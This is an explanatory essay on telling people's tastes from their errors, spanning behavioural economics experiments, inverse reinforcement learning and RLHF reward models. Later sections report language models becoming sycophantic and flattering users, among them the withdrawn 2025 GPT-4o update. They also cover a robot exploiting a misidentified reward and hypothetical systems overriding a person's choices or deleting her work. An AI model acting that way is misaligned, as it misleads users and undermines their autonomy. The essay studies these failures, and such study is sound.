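The common ratio effect violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after you mix each with a third lottery in the same proportion. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested this axiom online with 500 people.

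| Percentage of conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

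Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes. This is reasonable for the axioms as a group, because participants had accepted the rules themselves and were free to drop them. The evidence on independence is much weaker. Online, people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit that rule just as often, which suggests some people will follow whatever rule is in front of them. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) than to drop it (17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that careful thinkers come to agree with Savage.

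*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data axiom by axiom and found that people clearly revised in favour of only two of the six. The first was transitivity, and the second was the one the diner with the oysters violated, that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change which of the others a person picks. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second axiom, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence of people revising in favour of independence. They note that this fits a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky and a 2024 study by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people went on violating independence even after reading Savage's argument for it.

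Those who kept their choices may have understood the argument and rejected it, which would favour the taste account. But Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise that they have violated a complicated axiom, even when someone points it out. Those who do revise their choices may be responding more to persuasion than to a better understanding. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching".

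### How noise can look like a taste

People often answer the same question differently when asked twice. This noise alone couldn't explain the lopsided preference reversals, but it can produce a common ratio effect.

Suppose a woman's tastes fit expected utility theory, with a utility of 10 for $3,000 and 11 for $4,000. A is then worth 10 and B 8.8, a difference of 1.2, while C is worth 2.5 and D 2.2, a difference of 0.3. If she chooses by the logit rule, with the same noise in both questions, she picks A 77% of the time and C 57% of the time. She therefore picks A and D 33% of the time, but B and C 13% of the time. An economist could easily mistake this pattern for a common ratio effect, when she just picks the lower-valued option more often in the second question because the two values are closer.

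McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking participants for valuations. With the gambles above, a participant would first name the sure sum as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. She would then name the prize that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory predicts the same figure both times. Noise will make the two figures differ but, under common assumptions, won't make either one systematically higher. They ran the experiment online with 900 people and found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect seems to reveal.

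Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations can be biased too. Suppose a man's utility is the square root of money, and he values an 80% chance of $10,000. Its expected utility is 80, so he should say $6,400. If noise moves that utility up or down by 5, he says $7,225 or $5,625, which average $6,425. The second valuation divides the probabilities by four, so he names the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $10,000. The same noise of 5 now moves the utility of the prize he names by 20. He says $10,000 or $3,600, which average $6,800, so the two averages differ although his tastes are the same. Economists can instead count how often each valuation is the higher one, but that requires assumptions about how the errors in the two answers are related.

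Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test of ordinary choices. In the example, noise lowered the woman's chance of choosing C but couldn't take it below 50%. So they count a common ratio effect only when most people choose A and most choose D. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this test and 7% show the reverse pattern.

If people's preferences differ, errors can produce even majority choices that violate the theory. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer the safer option in both choices, and 30 prefer the riskier one. In the first choice, 10 of the 30 pick A, the safer option, by mistake, so 80 people pick A. In the second, the 70 find the options so close that half of them pick D, the riskier option, as do all of the 30, so 65 people pick D. These numbers match Kahneman and Tversky's results, though nobody in the example has preferences that violate the theory.

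The example works only if noise affects different people in different questions, in just the right amounts. But a test that allows for this much noise can miss real violations of expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory. A test that allowed for noise of this kind rejected expected utility theory in 3 of them, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. So whether the classic results count against expected utility theory depends on how much noise an economist considers plausible.

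Some of the disagreement comes from the gambles economists chose. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,102 people about gambles with 20 different combinations of probabilities. With probabilities close to those in the classic experiments, they found both the common ratio effect and the pattern in Allais's original paradox. The common ratio effect disappeared when they scaled the probabilities down only a little, and Allais's pattern reversed across much of the range they tested. The usual forms of prospect theory don't predict this. They estimate that about half of the variation in people's valuations reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

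"Preference" in these studies means whatever remains after allowing for noise, so someone who misunderstands percentages in the same way every time would also appear to have a preference.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) looked for misunderstandings by removing the risk. A lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25. Its "mirror" pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but is described in the same roundabout way as the lottery. A mirror has no risk, so a taste for or against risk can't affect what someone will pay for it.

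Participants nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, as if they gave small percentages too much weight and large ones too little. They even seemed averse to losses when they couldn't lose anything. Those who made these mistakes most with mirrors also showed the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complex.

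Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, replied that the experiment had confused people. Three-quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Participants also valued a plainly worse option above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, valuations of lotteries and mirrors looked very different.

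Random answers can produce the same pattern as the weights in prospect theory. Suppose 80% of people value every mirror correctly and 20% name random sums between $0 and $25, which average $12.50. The average answer will be $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. People will appear to overweight small percentages and underweight large ones, even though none of them is applying such weights.

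Oprea answered that people's mistakes with mirrors predicted their anomalies with lotteries about as well among participants who had made no errors in training. In a shorter reply on the blog Data Colada, he added that he wasn't rejecting prospect theory, which had always been descriptive, and that economists had long been ambivalent about what it describes.

The correlation is Oprea's best evidence, because random answers from confused participants can't easily explain it. It suggests that some people make the same mistake in both tasks. But it doesn't show that the whole anomaly is a mistake, and the different valuations among those who understood the task could reflect a taste about risk.

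### Doing the best with a limited mind

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured confusion by asking people how sure they were that they had made the best decision by their own standards. Those who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, so their answers were closer to the middle. Making the problem more complex had the same effect. An article on VoxEU gives the example of Barack Obama, who called the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound "50:50" when his intelligence officers' estimates ranged from 30% to 95%.

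As Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe the model, thinking about a problem produces noise, and a person who is unsure gives more weight to a mental default. Someone who gives 60% of the weight to the stated probability and 40% to a default of 50% treats a 10% chance as 26% and a 90% chance as 74%.

That may be the best she can do, even though it looks like an error. Suppose she has only a fuzzy impression of each probability, and most of the chances she meets are in the middle range. When something strikes her as a 10% chance, her impression is more likely to be too low than too high, so she will be closer on average if she guesses above 10%. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people what they would pay for lotteries. They explained every departure from the lottery's average payout in this way, as the best possible adaptation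 to mental noise.

By Bernheim's definition, the woman who treats 10% as 26% makes a mistake whenever this changes her choice. In the model, however, she could not do better by guessing differently, given her mental limits. Both descriptions are correct. They differ only in whether they treat those limits as part of her circumstances, like her income, or as a distortion that an economist should remove.

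Models of costly attention raise the same question. Suppose a woman can pick between two insurance policies, and working out which is better would take an hour that she values at $20. She knows there is one chance in four that the less familiar policy is better, by $60. Working it out would gain her $15 on average, less than the hour is worth to her, so she sensibly buys the familiar one. Stigler and Becker's shopper, who returns to the same shop to avoid searching, behaves similarly.

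If the less familiar policy is better, she has bought the wrong one through inattention, although she was right not to spend the hour. Requiring insurers to print a clear comparison would make her $15 better off on average, while forcing her to study the policies would leave her $5 worse off. An economist who attributes her purchase to taste would conclude that the familiar name is worth at least $60 to her, and would see no benefit in printing the comparison.

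## Can a learning system separate what people want from how they err?

Engineers who build a machine to act for people need some account of what those people want. Writing one down is hard even for simple tasks such as clearing a table. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it from behaviour instead. The result is a reward function, which does the job of an economist's utility function. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a known reward to behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.)

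Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what may be the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes based on these preferences improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Knowing why travellers avoid a road also makes it possible to predict what they will do when the road changes, whereas a system trained to copy their choices is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on.

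Economists have estimated tastes from sequences of choices since the 1980s. Economics and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the logit choice rule, but they don't always interpret it the same way. Suppose a commuter takes the slower road one day in ten. Economists usually assume that she had a reason they couldn't observe, such as an errand, so the slower road was best for her that day. An early version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same choice as a mistake.

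Even if people never err, more than one reward can fit their behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the commuter, that gives −0.1 for the fast road and −2.3 for the slow one. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but we can't use it to predict what she would do if the fast road had a toll. If she plans well and the observer sees her in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward fits, apart from a constant added to every value.

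### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know how well the person plans. They divided a person into a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her errors, from present bias to forgetfulness. If π is what she would do in every possible situation, then

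p(R) = π

This is the economists' problem in another notation. A taste account explains choices mostly through R, and an error account relies more on p, but the observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows π completely, so more data can't help.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner (a rule that maps rewards to behaviour) turns that reward into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. It would be an absurd account of a person, but nothing the person does contradicts it.

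Suppose a woman eats cake every evening when she could have fruit. Here are three of the explanations that fit.

| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for cake, 0 for fruit | Picks the best option | Cake |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for cake, 0 for fruit | Picks the worst option | Fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 for both | Picks cake whatever the reward | Either |

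All three predict cake every evening. So does the more ordinary explanation that she would rather eat fruit but has present bias.

The rational explanation resembles the Chicago position, because it attributes everything she does to her tastes. But Stigler and Becker required tastes to be stable, and this reward need not be. If she ate fruit whenever it was at the front of the canteen, the reward would be 1 for fruit on exactly those occasions. Becker and Murphy's theory could also have failed a test, for example if smokers had ignored news of a coming price rise, but no response to prices could count against a reward defined as 1 for whatever she does at each price.

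A helper that can't tell these explanations apart may serve her badly. Regret is the gap between the best reward she could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. Suppose each dessert is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, when the helper serves a dessert worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the helper tosses a coin every evening, its expected regret with those values is 1 whichever dessert she wants, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

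This bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward, even one under which a woman has hated every cake she ever ate. It rules out a guarantee for a helper that makes no assumptions, but it doesn't show how badly a sensible helper would do.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't eliminate the anti-rational explanation, even though that explanation looks contrived. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

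Running the planner on the reward must produce the woman's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour alone. Each explanation in the table is that program with a few lines added. In the rational one, the added lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. The three absurd explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

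A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to separate the parts of her behaviour that reflect what she wants from the parts that are errors. If the behaviour takes 10,000 lines of code to describe, the absurd explanations might take 10,010 and a sensible one 10,500. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. One of their arguments is that a sensible explanation has to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it matters less for wine. They also note that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

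Another part of the result doesn't need the conjecture. If every want in the sensible explanation is reversed, and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only two minus signs longer. So simplicity can't distinguish a woman who values her health but gives in to cake from one who wants to be ill but pursues the opposite of what she wants.

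The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is as long as a book. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in such a language. They restrict it to languages in which a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or changing a sign, are short, and they leave it to intuition how short these must be.

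This is a good reply. Whoever designed the special language would already have to know which explanation was sensible, so the language would contain the answer before anyone observed the woman.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three in the table, but it allows mixtures of them, such as one in which the woman is indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

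Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation can't give a learning system the "normative assumptions" it needs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Köszegi and Rabin had reached a similar conclusion about economics. People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

Observing a person's brain activity might help, but it also requires assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win his money and believe she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident play, that he has the better cards. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, money would be the more likely motive. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the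 cards.

### Assuming a particular error

Researchers had already started to build such assumptions into their programs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people with false beliefs or present bias. In their model, a person values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient she is.

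Suppose a woman who doesn't foresee her own impatience values a doughnut at 10, k is 1, and each step takes a minute. She ignores a doughnut shop four minutes away and sets out for a vegetarian café seven minutes away. After five minutes she passes another branch of the doughnut shop and goes in. This makes no sense if we assume she is rational, because a rational person who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch.

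If we know how she discounts, we can work out from her detour roughly how much she values the café. When she set out, the nearer doughnut was worth 10/5, or 2, so the café must have been worth more than 16 for her to head there (16/8 is 2). At the door of the second shop, the doughnut was worth the full 10, so the café must be worth less than 30, or she would have walked the last two minutes (30/3 is 10). The café is therefore worth between 16 and 30 to her, which means she prefers it to a doughnut, but not by enough to resist one when she is at the shop door.

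Evans and colleagues had a program infer a walker's preferences from simulated walks. In one test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version that assumed consistent planning inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

A probability of 59% is not much better than a guess, and the program reached it with only a few kinds of people to choose from, none of them anti-rational. One walk could also fit several explanations. A woman who takes a longer route may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed.

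Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such walks, after showing them earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanations. This suggests that the program's assumptions are much like people's, though it can't show that the assumptions are true.

A known error can even reveal more about what a person wants than perfect rationality would. If the woman had been perfectly patient and gone straight to the café, we would have learned only that it was worth more than 10 to her. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan made this point in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one example, a person can try for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she wants more.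 An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so we can tell which she prefers.

These gains depend on assuming the right error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A system that assumes he has present bias might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

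A system that models people's errors also has a reason to overrule their choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a system that knows what an imperfectly rational person wants can always do better by controlling her actions. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet represent self-determination, so taking control from her doesn't count as a loss.

### Learning the errors from data

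Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing an error in advance by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Because of the impossibility result, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. But a person who always does the opposite of what she wants can also fit that assumption, so they added one of two others: that she plans nearly as well as possible, or that the researchers already know what she wants in some of the tasks.

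Economists relied on the same kind of knowledge in the auction for a jar of coins. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players. Because the researchers could assume that the players wanted to win, they could infer the servers' mistaken beliefs from where they served. Shah and colleagues' method also applies the errors it infers to tasks where people's wants are unknown. This is plausible for similar tasks but less so for different ones, such as bidding for coins and deciding to smoke. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different areas of life.

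They tested the method on simulated walkers with known errors, including shortsightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network only approximated a planner, and the resulting loss of accuracy far outweighed this benefit. Assuming a slightly wrong kind of rationality and computing its plans exactly usually gave better results. Better networks could reduce that loss, but the method would still need its assumptions.

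### How wrong can the model of a person be?

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model affects what a system infers people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results on this question.

When people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of their behaviour can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong reward. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a woman can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer sees her choose 0.9. Under the observer's model, people tend to choose settings towards the end they like, so the observer concludes that she likes high settings. In fact she likes low ones, but has an odd attraction to a very narrow range around 0.9. She rarely chooses a setting in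 that range, so the model is nearly right about her overall, but the observer's only evidence came from the range where the model is wrong.

Hong and colleagues built this error to fall exactly on the observed choices, and they consider it unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The average error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's in the situations she meets. The number c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. The condition roughly means that as the reward for one option rises, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where the condition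 fails, although it sounds natural.

Their experiments were reassuring. The researchers simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or were too shortsighted, and in each case small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing spot. As the researchers made the model more like the real players, the estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

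This is encouraging for tasks of that kind. But the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer. Nobody can check the smoker's reward in that way. The proof also assumes that, with a correct model of the person, the data would be enough to identify the right reward, so it applies only once someone has dealt with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

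### Theory in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly clarified what a system learns when its assumptions are wrong. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward. This is compatible with the Lunar Lander results, since the reward may be only slightly wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* follows Shah and colleagues in learning from data how people behave, and allows their behaviour to be suboptimal in any way.

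*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner that assumes the wrong model of how a person decides still gets a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own. The problem is hard to notice because the calculation produces an answer whether or not the model is right. The same is true when developers fit the logit rule to raters' comparisons of AI answers.

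Another approach is to look for conclusions that don't depend on which reward is right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a quantity can be identified even when the reward cannot, as long as the quantity is the same under every reward that fits the choices. Bernheim did something similar for pension defaults when he looked for a policy that was best under every reading of what workers wanted. But the set of rewards that fit depends on the assumed planner. If any planner is allowed, every reward fits, and hardly any useful conclusion holds for all of them.

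*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what we can infer about an AI system, rather than a person, from its behaviour. Systems that have behaved identically so far may have different internal models of the world, and so may act differently when conditions change. The paper works out which actions remain possible given this uncertainty.

People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that observes someone's choices while she learns what she likes. In its example, a film viewer tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The system observes what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

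What the system can infer about a viewer's tastes depends on how she learns. Suppose first that she makes fewer and fewer mistakes, so that her average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and the system always recommends whatever she watched last, her total loss from following it will be at most 1 more than her total loss from her own choices. But the system can't learn how she ranks the other genres. If she only watches thrillers, she may love them and hate everything else, or she may like every genre equally.

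Now suppose she follows the logit rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become more accurate over time. In the long run she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If the system knows how noisy her choices are, it can infer from these shares how much more she values one genre than another. With the noise level used earlier for raters, thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than documentaries. Her early choices mislead the system, but they count for less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the system's average error then shrinks towards zero, provided she keeps choosing every option often enough. They left open how quickly a system could learn to match her whole pattern of choices.

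So the viewer who keeps making random mistakes reveals more about her tastes than the one who stops making them. But both models assume that her errors of judgement fade with experience. A smoker who still breaks her Sunday plans after thirty years fits neither model, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the study of people with lasting limits to future work. Two other 2026 papers, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, address imperfect planning more directly, but Rawat and Rust found relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who can't plan perfectly, or on telling whether such people can't work out the best choice or have false beliefs about the world.

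## What does a reward model do with its raters' errors?

Random errors by raters do little harm to a reward model, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. An error that many raters share does more harm, because the reward model learns it as a preference and training can then exaggerate it.

### From a slight lean to a fixed habit

Take again the raters who compare equally good answers of different lengths. If they choose carelessly, the longer answer wins about half the time and both answers get the same score. Now suppose length impresses them a little, and 60% pick the longer answer. The gap in scores that best fits these choices is

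r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405

More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

When one answer is better, careless raters narrow the gap between the two scores, but the better answer still scores higher. If 90% of attentive raters would pick the better answer, the gap is 2.2. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the better answer wins 82% of the time and the gap falls to 1.5.

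Checking whether raters agree can catch carelessness, but not a bias they share. Taking the majority view of three raters makes the length problem worse, raising the longer answer's win rate to 64.8% and the gap to 0.61. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working under the same conditions may give raters the same bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model on a reward model's scores.) In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a frequency proportional to

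old frequency × exp(s × score)

where s measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose the model starts out writing long and short answers equally often. Each unit of s multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5, so long answers make up 60% of the total when s is 1, 88% when s is 5 and 98% when s is 10. Four raters in ten preferred the short answer, but the model has almost stopped writing it.

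Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and showing the user the one that scores highest. If it writes four, at least one will be long 94% of the time, and the user will then see a long one. That would happen even if the gap were only 0.01.

### Flattery, padding and jargon

Shapira and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. They had a model answer factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, writing 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer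 on the others.

Raters may favour agreement because they like a reply that is kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Liking kindness could be a taste, while the mistaken belief leads to an error, but both produce the same comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the replies, since that person is likely to share the misconception.

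How strongly raters reject an answer matters as well as how often they reject it. Suppose nine agreeing replies each narrowly beat a correction, with 55% of the votes, and a tenth loses badly, with 5%. The agreeing replies then score 0.11 less than the correction on average, because the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested how reward models respond to flattery, length, lists, jargon and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features while changing as little else as possible, then compared reward models' preferences with people's. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in 39.4% of cases. For jargon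 and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time.

Some of these preferences seem to start with the raters. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Jargon can make an answer seem expert without making it more useful. But the reward models relied on such features much more than people did. In the rewritten pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

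A reward model can add errors of its own. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robots and raters who judged by a known reward. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the examples the spoon had approached from the front, so the reward model had learned that further back was better, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

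One response to biased raters is to replace them with written rules or another AI system, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for that. But in a test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges favored flattery more than people did. Three leading language models of early 2025, asked to judge the answers directly, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

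### The update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

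Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A user who enjoys being flattered and clicks thumbs-up has made no obvious mistake about what she enjoys. OpenAI still had grounds to call the result a failure, because its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That amounts to trusting people's later judgment of a conversation over their judgment at the time, much as Gruber and Köszegi trusted the smoker's Sunday plans over her Monday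 purchase.

### Do language models pick up human tastes?

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on questions that psychologists designed to expose human biases. One pair of questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000, then choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Here most people gamble. But the final amounts are the same in both questions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

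On preference questions like this one, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 gave it to only one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and more advanced models answered less like people and were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question.

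Bini and colleagues suggest that advanced models may have more human-like preferences partly because their developers rely more on human feedback, and may have better beliefs because more data and computing power help them find the statistical facts. The explanation for preferences would fit the length example, in which training passes on raters' leanings. But the researchers did not test it, and models could also have picked up human preferences from the text they learned from. The evidence covers a handful of questions and models that companies have long since replaced.

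### Remedies, and what each one calls an error

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate tastes from errors. This applies to raters' comparisons too, so every remedy requires an assumption about what counts as an error.

The most direct way to correct for raters' errors is to name them in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer raters had rejected also contained one of the five features, which taught the models to score those features lower. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For lists, however, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did, so the retraining treated a taste as an error.

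Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough points from any reply that endorses a user's false belief to keep training from making such replies more common. In the length example, the equivalent penalty on long answers would be 0.405. They proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, even when a reply only hints at it, and someone has to know that the user's belief is false.

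An older remedy changes the theory of what raters are judging. Researchers who train robots often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or its shortfall from the best possible behaviour:

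regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

Each "value" is the total reward still to come if the agent does everything right from that point. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a safe car's future is worth 10, an unavoidable crash is worth −100 and a scrape is worth −1. The speeding car loses no reward during its clip, but by the end it can't avoid the crash, so its value has fallen from 10 to −100 and its regret is 110. The scraped car starts at 9, because a scrape is the best it can manage, then loses 1 and ends at 10, so its regret is 0. The scraped car therefore does better on regret, even though the speeding car has the higher total reward during its clip.

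If people judge by regret, a system built on the assumption that they add up rewards will treat their choice of the scraped car as a mistake or a strange taste for scrapes. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's judgements better than summed rewards did. They also proved that, with enough judgements based on regret, a system can learn a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. But the method assumes that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and if they don't, the system will treat their misjudgements as tastes.

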